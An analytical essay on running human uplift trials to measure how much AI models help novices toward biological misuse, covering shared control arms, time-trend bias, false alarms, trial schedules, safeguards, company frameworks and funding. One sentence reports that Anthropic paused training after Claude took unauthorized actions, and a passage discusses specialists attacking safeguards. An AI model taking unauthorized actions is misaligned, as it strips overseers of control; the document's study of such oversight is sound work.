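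Concurrent controls can still mislead if the probability of being assigned to each arm changes during the trial. A team that follows the √k rule enlarges the control arm relative to each model's arm as models enter. Suppose model A starts with 50 participants and 50 controls, at a time when 7% of people pass with or without AI. Two more models then join, and the trial adds 25 people to model A's arm and 43 to the control arm, at a time when 15% pass in either arm. Model A's overall pass rate is 9.7% and the control arm's is 10.7%, so the model seems to make people perform slightly worse although it has no effect. Comparing the arms within each period and then combining the results removes the error.

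When deciding whether a model is safe to release, the main result should come from concurrent controls because they require the fewest assumptions. Sharing a control arm still reduces the number of participants needed when models' testing periods overlap.

#### Adjusting for the time period

A team can also estimate how much results have drifted and correct for it. The usual analysis divides the trial into periods and fits an equation in which each person's expected result is a starting level plus an effect for their arm and an effect for the period. This analysis works only if another model's arm was open in both the old and new periods, because that arm helps link the two periods.

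| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6.6% | 11% |
| Older model | 12% | 16.4% |
| New model | – | 15% |

Here the control arm and the older model's arm both rise by 4.4 points. The analysis adds 4.4 points to the early control result and correctly estimates the new model's uplift at 4 points.

The correction depends on time affecting every arm equally. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* found that this kind of analysis keeps false positives at the intended rate when that is true, but may not otherwise. Viele prefers time adjustment to other uses of old data because trials commonly assume a constant treatment effect anyway.

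That assumption is harder to defend for AI than for most drugs. People get better at using models, so the same frozen model may help participants more in its second year than in its first. Suppose the older model's completion rate rises to 20% instead of 16.4%, while the control rate still rises only to 11%. If the groups are the same size, the analysis averages the two rises and estimates that today's controls would reach 11.9%. The new model's uplift then appears to be 3.1 points instead of the true 4, so participants' growing skill with AI makes the new model look safer than it is.

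The estimate also depends on the scale used. On the odds scale, the same figures would give about 3.9 points, because the older model roughly doubles the odds of success in both periods. The team therefore has to choose the scale before it sees the data. *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025) proposes further ways of adjusting for time, but a more flexible time trend cannot by itself show whether people are also getting more out of each model.

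#### Giving old data less weight

Bayesian methods can give old controls more weight the more closely their results match those of the new controls. Viele explains that most of these methods need the control arm's success rate to stay stable, a stronger assumption than time adjustment makes.

They work poorly in small uplift trials, because a few dozen people can't show whether the old and new control rates really differ. In a simplified example, 100 old controls have a completion rate of 6.6% and 40 new ones have a rate of 11%. If the team counts each old control as a quarter of a person, it estimates the control rate at 9.3%. If people using the new model have a completion rate of 15%, the uplift then appears to be 5.7 points instead of 4. The error is smaller than it would be if the old controls counted fully, but the confidence interval would not reflect it.

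The FDA accepts old controls only in rare circumstances for trials meant to prove that a drug works. It wants researchers to agree to their use before the trial starts, so that nobody turns to old data after seeing a disappointing control arm. It also recommends repeating the analysis with concurrent controls alone. RAPS's *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance* reports that BIO, a biotechnology trade group, asked the agency for clearer terms and for language on reporting how much old data contributes to a result.

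An uplift team could follow the same rules and publish both estimates. If including the old data turned an alarming result into a reassuring one, the developer should act on the concurrent comparison. Viele also warns against recruiting fewer new controls because old ones are expected to make up the difference.

### False alarms and false reassurance

A trial that tests one model after another will probably raise a false alarm eventually. If six models give no help and the team runs an independent test of each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. With a shared control arm, the chance of any false alarm is somewhat lower, but the chance of several at once is higher, because one unlucky control group affects every comparison.

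The FDA generally doesn't ask researchers to correct for testing several different drugs in one trial, since nobody would correct for testing them in separate trials. It makes an exception for closely related treatments, such as different doses of the same drug. Each model release is a separate decision, and a correction would make it easier to miss a real danger, so there is a case for not correcting even though successive models from one developer might seem to fit this exception. With the effect size that Active Site planned for and 75 people per arm, dividing the 5% false-positive rate among six models would raise the chance of missing a dangerous model from about 9% to 28%.

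If a model's apparent uplift might be a false alarm, the developer can tighten the model's safeguards for a few weeks while the team adds participants to the model's arm and the control arm. The developer can loosen the safeguards again if the effect disappears in the new participants.

False reassurance is a bigger problem because nobody follows it up. If all six models gave substantial help and each test had 80% power, the trial would have a 74% chance of missing at least one. A later alarm might lead the team to recheck earlier models, but by then people would have been using those models for months.

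Sharing controls can also make several models look safe at once. If the true completion rate without AI is 6.6%, a group of 113 controls should produce seven or eight successes, but it will produce 12 or more about one time in 14. Every model tested against that group would then look at least four points less helpful than it is. A bigger control arm makes this less likely, which is another reason to follow the √k rule.

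#### Looking at results early

Interim analyses mean testing the same growing set of results more than once. Five evenly spaced looks with an ordinary 5% test raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. The usual solution is to require stronger evidence early on. For a trial with one look halfway through, a common rule sets the threshold at 0.5% for that look and 4.8% at the end, which keeps the overall risk at 5%. Under this rule, if three of the first 38 controls had succeeded, about 13 of the first 38 people with the model would have to succeed to trigger an early alarm.

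An interim analysis is useful only if it comes in time to change something. maj-biostat's *ICH Adaptive designs for clinical trials E20*, a statistician's notes on draft international guidance, points out that fast enrolment leaves no time to examine the data before the trial is full. That would be true if an entire panel started on the same day, but in the 20-week example, half of a model's participants have joined by week 10 and finished their sessions by week 18. With two weeks for grading and analysis, an early warning could reach the developer at week 20, ten weeks before the final result.

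It is reasonable to stop a trial early to raise an alarm, but not to declare a model safe. Drug trials often drop a treatment that looks unlikely to work, and if they are wrong, patients lose a useful drug. In a misuse trial, the same rule would end testing while the evidence was still thin. If none of the first 38 people with a model succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.6%, and with no successes among 75 people, it could be as high as 3.9%. A team that needs the places for a newer model can close the arm, but it should report the question as unanswered.

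Early results can also leak through the shared controls. Suppose the team publishes a finished model's result, including the control arm's 7% pass rate. If staff can see that 12% of participants have passed across the control arm and a newer model's equally large arm, they can work out that the newer model's rate is 17%. The FDA suggests limiting access to combined figures like these and appointing an independent committee to monitor the data. That committee could privately warn a developer when its model crosses the alarm threshold, and delay publishing the control arm's pass rate until the overlapping arms have closed.

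### When the control arm can't avoid AI

Blocking AI and finding people willing to work without it are hard even in a short trial, and a rolling trial has to do both for years. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that cheating is likely to be a bigger problem in these trials than in drug trials, because a control patient usually can't obtain an experimental drug elsewhere.

If secret AI use in the control arm grows over time, models can appear to get safer as they improve. The example below assumes that control participants who cheat get as much help from AI as the model arm does.

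| Model | Real uplift | Controls secretly using AI | Uplift the trial measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 points | 5% | 9.5 points |
| Second | 11 points | 20% | 8.8 points |
| Third | 12 points | 40% | 7.2 points |

Besides blocking AI, practitioners suggested keeping participants in different arms physically apart and offering an "amnesty" at the end, when people could admit to using AI without penalty. The answers would show whether cheating was increasing. Some practitioners would also remove the data of people who admit to it, but that creates another bias if those who cheated were the ones struggling, because the remaining controls would look more capable than the original group. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and separately report the result without those who admitted cheating.

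Eventually it may be easier to compare new models only with an older one, much as Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. Everyone in the trial would have AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part. Keeping the older model's arm open for several years would also help adjust for changes over time, because it would link the early and late periods.

Comparing a new model with an older one takes far more people than comparing it with no AI, because the older model already provides some of the help. Suppose 6.6% of participants succeed without AI, 12% with the older model and 15% with the new one. A one-sided 5% test with 90% power would need about 230 people per arm to compare the new model with no AI, and about 2,200 per arm to compare it with the older model. Most teams would have to use graded scores instead of pass rates, or accept that they could detect only large jumps between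 models.

The choice of older model matters even more, because if the team always compares a release with the one just before it, danger can build up without any single result looking alarming. Suppose the alarm threshold is five percentage points and each of six successive models adds three. No comparison reaches the threshold, but the success rate has risen by 18 points. One of the practitioners called this the "boiling frog" problem. The team can avoid it by using one frozen model as the reference for the whole series and applying the alarm threshold to the total rise from that model.

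The team will eventually have to replace the reference model, because its developer may stop running it or the tasks may become too easy for people who use it. The team should then keep the old and new reference models open together long enough to measure the difference between them. With 75 people on each and success rates around 12%, the 95% confidence interval for that difference would extend about 10 percentage points either way. Every later estimate of the total rise would include that uncertainty, so the team should change the reference model as rarely as it can.

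## How often to run trials, and what to rely on in between

Righetti mentions the continuous trial only as a possibility. His essay for METR mainly proposes a slower, cheaper approach, in which researchers would run a large, careful trial of several models about twice a year, and more often later on. Developers would still run automated tests on every release, and the trials would help show how far to trust those tests.

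### How a twice-yearly cycle would work

The essay leaves the details open, but a cycle might have four steps:

1. On a fixed cut-off date, the team takes the most capable models it can get and starts a trial.
2. It runs the usual automated tests on the same models.
3. When the trial ends, it checks whether the models with higher scores also gave people more help.
4. Until the next trial, developers use that comparison to interpret the scores of new releases.

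A trial can cover several models by giving one arm access to all of them or by giving each model its own arm. Active Site gave everyone in the model arm the whole collection, which requires no extra participants and estimates what a novice can do with all the models together. To check whether test scores predict how much a model helps, the team needs a separate arm for each model, and even then the comparison is imprecise. Suppose each arm has 75 people, and 10% complete the tasks with one model and 14% with a higher-scoring one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 14 percentage points, so the team could not tell whether the higher-scoring model helped more. It would have to combine several trials, or use graded scores, to estimate how much extra help comes with a given rise in the test score.

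New models also have to wait for the next trial. The table below counts time from the day a developer releases the model and assumes 11 weeks from cut-off to result, as in a fully prepared laboratory trial.

| Trials a year | Average wait for a result | Longest wait | Yearly cost at the 2025 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 weeks | 63 weeks | $1.9 million |
| 2 | 24 weeks | 37 weeks | $3.8 million |
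| 4 | 18 weeks | 24 weeks | $7.6 million |

Running four trials a year instead of two shortens the average wait for results by less than seven weeks, because each trial still takes 11 weeks. With two trials a year, a developer that releases a flagship every ten weeks would release two or three between cut-off dates. If each trial includes only the newest flagship, most flagships will never have their own trial.

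The schedule looks feasible, since Active Site planned two eight-week rounds in 2026 that started 90 days apart. But the trials may produce a series of null results for some time, each useful mainly for the upper bound it puts on uplift. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of the model arm to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. If the control arm stays at 6.6%, a trial would need about 700 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting even the difference forecast for 2030. The forecasters may be too cautious, though, because newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

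### Whether a developer can undo a release

Under this proposal, people will use some models for months before anyone tests them in a trial. Righetti defends this only when the developer can largely reverse the release, misuse is unlikely, and the next trial is not too far away.

Reversing a release is technically easy when the model stays on its developer's servers. The US government had Claude Fable 5 suspended in June 2026, as Parekh recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). But a dangerous trial result would probably apply to the model's successors too. If the result took 24 weeks, two newer flagships would be on sale, and the developer would have to tighten the safeguards on all three models before it had trial results for the newer two. It should also search any records it has kept to find people who tried to misuse the model in the meantime.

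Whether a few months of higher risk is tolerable depends on the size of the risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when the forecasters were told to assume that a repeat of Active Site's trial had found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

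An extra 0.4 percentage points of risk a year comes to about 0.18 points over a 24-week wait. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be about $1.8 billion, nearly a thousand times the price of the Active Site trial. This overstates the cost of one late result, because the forecasters were imagining a world with many capable models, and a prompt result would not remove all of the extra risk. But even 1% of that loss would pay for nine trials.

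A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the twice-yearly schedule doesn't suit one that might be dangerous. The developer could instead offer the model on its own servers first, run a trial over the next 11 weeks, and publish the weights only if the result was acceptable. The trial should use a version of the model that has had its refusals removed and been given some extra training for the task, because anyone who downloads the weights could make both changes.

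Open-weight competitors also limit how long a closed release stays reversible. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. With a six-month lead, the average trial result would arrive about two weeks before a comparable open-weight model. If the lead were shorter, users would already have an alternative that no developer could switch off by the time the result arrived.

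### Four policies for a model with no result

Under any schedule, a developer will sometimes have a finished model but no trial result for it. The table below compares what the developer would do under four policies.

| Policy | What the developer does without a timely result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small trial before every release | Waits briefly, or relies on automated tests | A reassuring result is weak evidence |
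| Large trials twice a year | Releases the model, relying on the last trial and automated tests | A far more capable model can go on sale untested |
| Trial when automated scores jump | Releases the model with extra safeguards while the trial runs | The scores can miss a jump |
| No release until a trial ends | Waits | Competitors may not wait |

Small trials almost always finish in time, but they can't rule out much. Running five such trials a year doesn't solve this, because each tests a different model. Small trials are better for noticing a new kind of help, which a larger trial should then measure.

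A trigger based on automated tests directs money to the models that most need a trial, if the tests can identify them. Suppose a developer runs a trial whenever a new model scores at least 5 points higher than the previous model on a 300-question test, and the previous model scored 57%. If the two sets of answers are independent, an equally capable model would trigger a trial about 11% of the time. A model that was really 8 points better would fail to trigger one more than a fifth of the time. Adding more tests would catch more real jumps but lead to more unnecessary trials.

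The developer should compare each model with the last one tested in a human trial, because several small improvements can add up to a large one. It also needs a rule for adding safeguards during the 11 weeks before a triggered trial produces a result, because the trial offers no protection until it ends.

If trials can overlap, a developer that launches a flagship every ten weeks could wait for every trial and still keep that pace, with each model coming out 11 weeks later than before. But the delay would hurt its competitive position. Lotz, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), quotes Amodei as writing that US frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", so 11 weeks could use up most of a lead.

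Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, cites this kind of competition as the reason for a major change. Anthropic previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

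A combination looks better than any of the four alone. Large trials on fixed dates would provide the baseline, and a jump in scores would trigger stronger safeguards and an extra trial. Developers would hold a release until they had a trial result if they planned to publish the weights, or if the model was so far ahead of the last one tested that the earlier result was a poor guide.

### Applying safeguards before there is proof

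Developers can rely on safeguards between trials only if the safeguards already exist. Righetti estimates that the classifiers developers use to block dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build. A developer that starts building them after a trial produces alarming results has to withdraw the model for that long or leave it available without them. Starting early also gives the developer time to learn from attacks and customer complaints, so that its classifiers block fewer legitimate scientific questions.

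Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model required them. It had concluded that it could not clearly rule out the danger, as it had done for earlier models. Its trial of Opus 4, with at most ten people in each group, could not settle the question. Running a larger trial would have meant either delaying the release for months or releasing the model with weaker protections for months.

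Anthropic plans to maintain or improve these protections, which include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

This changes the purpose of a trial. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing if it reached the next capability level without adequate protections, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Under that policy, a test result could halt a release. Once the protections are in place by default, a trial can no longer prompt the developer to add them.

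A trial could justify loosening safeguards, but only with strong evidence that uplift is small. In the earlier example, ruling out a 5-point rise took about 420 people per arm. A small trial with no significant result should not be enough to remove a safeguard, just as the lack of a trial was not a reason to leave it out.

Trials can also help a developer decide what to protect next. For models that cross its threshold for new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend the protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. A trial that shows where people get the most help would inform this work even if the overall effect was not significant.

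A trial can also test the safeguards. Suppose 7% of people succeed with the internet alone, 15% with a helpful-only model and 8% with the public version. The safeguards would have removed seven of the eight percentage points of uplift. However, novices are poor at finding ways around filters, so the developer would also need specialists to attack the safeguards.

Even when the approach works, its filters hinder legitimate biology. It works badly for open-weight models, because users can train away the refusals and run the model without any filter.

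### What rules and company frameworks ask for

None of the documents below requires a developer to complete a human trial before each release. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its July 2025 text lists human uplift studies, question sets and adversarial testing among examples of ways to assess severe risks. It also calls for an updated report at least every six months on a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. Two trials a year would fit that schedule, but a developer could also meet it with automated tests.

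Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its public models every three to six months, regardless of when it releases them. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. This is close to Righetti's proposal, but it adds a trigger for more capable models, and the "evaluations" that the reports must contain need not include human trials. In a footnote to its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so developers would not need a new one for each release.

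OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 separates automated tests, which the company can run often, from slower "deep dives" that check their results. A deep dive can be a laboratory study, but OpenAI can also choose other kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, relies on regular early-warning tests with alert thresholds low enough to warn the company that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of testing. That buffer is also useful for human trials, since a team could start one at the alert and have weeks or months to finish it.

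The US executive order of June 2026 covers only the government's access to models, and a developer that voluntarily gives the government time with a model does not have to wait for a trial.

GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the EU build on company frameworks. If the companies leave human trials optional, lawmakers who borrow from their frameworks may do the same. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that includes testing and auditing. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details, which include mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and a government power to block releases. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports both but expects disputes over which releases to block, given the state of risk assessment science.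 Regular trials would give regulators better evidence for those decisions, if the law gave testers enough time to run them.

### Anthropic's delay and release pause

In that essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026) that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it.

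Developers can therefore move release dates when they want to. Investors did not seem to mind at first. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026), although one morning's price is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost.

It is much less clear that a developer would change its schedule for a human trial. Anthropic's release pause depends on better classifiers, and the announcement doesn't tie it to a trial result. The pretraining delay comes before the model exists, so it gives a trial team more time to recruit but no extra time with the finished model. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues. Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too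 low.

Another of Amodei's measures could be more useful to trial teams. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. For legislation, Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. The model would be finished during this period, so a team could test it instead of an early checkpoint. A 16-hour written trial might fit into 14 days if participants and graders were ready. An 11-week laboratory trial would fit into 90 days but not 60. The rule would also need to cover public release, because a waiting period for internal research doesn't stop a company from selling the model.

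Earlier pauses in 2026 came after things had gone wrong. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes one, and in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman says a security breach forced his company to pause training. Former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Trial teams need predictability because they have to book a laboratory and recruit participants weeks ahead, so they can rarely use a pause they learn about on the day.

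### Objections to a programme of periodic trials

Some critics argue that novice trials detect danger too late. Experts know what to ask a model and can spot a bad answer, so they may benefit long before a beginner can finish a laboratory task. If developers wait for novices to succeed, they may miss when AI first becomes dangerous for experts to use.

This is a good reason to test experts as well, but novices still matter because there are so many more of them. Suppose there are 100 novices for every expert who wants to cause harm, and AI raises the expert's chance of success from 20% to 30% and each novice's from 0.1% to 0.3%. On average, that adds 0.1 successful attacks by experts and 0.2 by novices, although no realistic trial could detect the novices' improvement. A programme could test novices in one half of the year and trained biologists in the other.

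Righetti also wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. He expects them to be harder to run, because expert teams are scarce, success in new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. For the most skilled experts, a trial with good statistical power may be impossible. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons refers to world-leading specialists, who might number only in the hundreds. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between teams that have such a specialist and teams that have the model would take about 63 specialists.

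Another objection is that human trials will become impractical as development speeds up. Education researchers Alicea and McCormick already make a version of this objection in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* (2026). They argue that randomized trials assume a stable product, while developers of AI teaching tools change theirs constantly. They recommend starting with rapid tests of particular design choices and running large trials once the tool is stable. The rapid tests can be quick because the software records how teachers use it.

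The staged approach also applies to misuse, but the rapid tests are weaker there. A school can see whether teachers plan lessons differently, but a developer can't ethically let attackers try a model and count how many succeed. The developer therefore has to use stand-in tasks at every stage, and only a trial with people shows how those tasks relate to what people can do. Misuse trials also measure some things that change more slowly than the models do, such as how many novices succeed without AI and where they get stuck.

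Faster development would still make this schedule less useful. If flagships came every five weeks, a developer would release four or five during the average 24-week wait, and the tested models would soon be far behind the newest ones. More frequent trials would help only a little, because each would still take 11 weeks. Developers would then have to rely more on safeguards or slow their releases.

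Companies could also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model helps people, and a small trial has a 50% chance of detecting the effect. A company that ran three such trials and published only the most reassuring one could report no significant uplift seven times out of eight. Registering trials in advance makes this harder, and a shared programme could go further by fixing its dates and a rule for choosing models. It might include each developer's most capable public model on 1 January and 1 July, and publish the name of any developer that refused access.

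A trial programme could handle secrets in its results the way Anthropic's policy handles them in risk reports. The company says it will disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason, and outside reviewers are to comment on whether the redactions were justified. But Anthropic guarantees outside review only when a report covers models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions, or when the trust that helps govern the company requests it.

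### Who could run and pay for a shared programme

Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool contributions or government AI safety institutes could run the trials. Money should not be the main difficulty. A trial of three models with a shared control arm needs about 280 people. Their wages would total $1.15 million at Active Site's 2026 rate. If other costs stayed at their 2025 level of about $1.27 million, two trials a year would cost roughly $4.8 million, or $1.6 million for each of three developers.

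Independence is harder to arrange. Under its policy, Anthropic should not choose outside reviewers that need continued work from AI companies like itself to survive. A trial team funded entirely by a pool of money from those companies would fail that test, even if no single company controlled it. The policy also bars reviewing organisations, and the people who do the reviews, from having a financial interest in Anthropic. A shared programme could adopt both rules for its staff and for the board that clears its results.

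In one workable arrangement, companies would pay a fixed amount several years in advance, so that none could withdraw its money after a bad result. A government or a foundation would provide a substantial share of the budget and choose the laboratory. The programme would decide which models to test, and the companies would supply access and technical help but have no vote on publication. Active Site's 2025 trial fell short of this because its review board included funders' representatives.

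A government institute would have security clearances and weapons expertise that a private laboratory can't easily obtain. But it might keep an alarming result secret or lose its budget when political priorities change. A private laboratory working under a public contract could keep the experienced staff whom Righetti considers the scarcest resource, while the institute checked the hazardous parts of the work. Both would still depend on developers for models that don't refuse requests, so the contract should settle that access before the first cut-off date.
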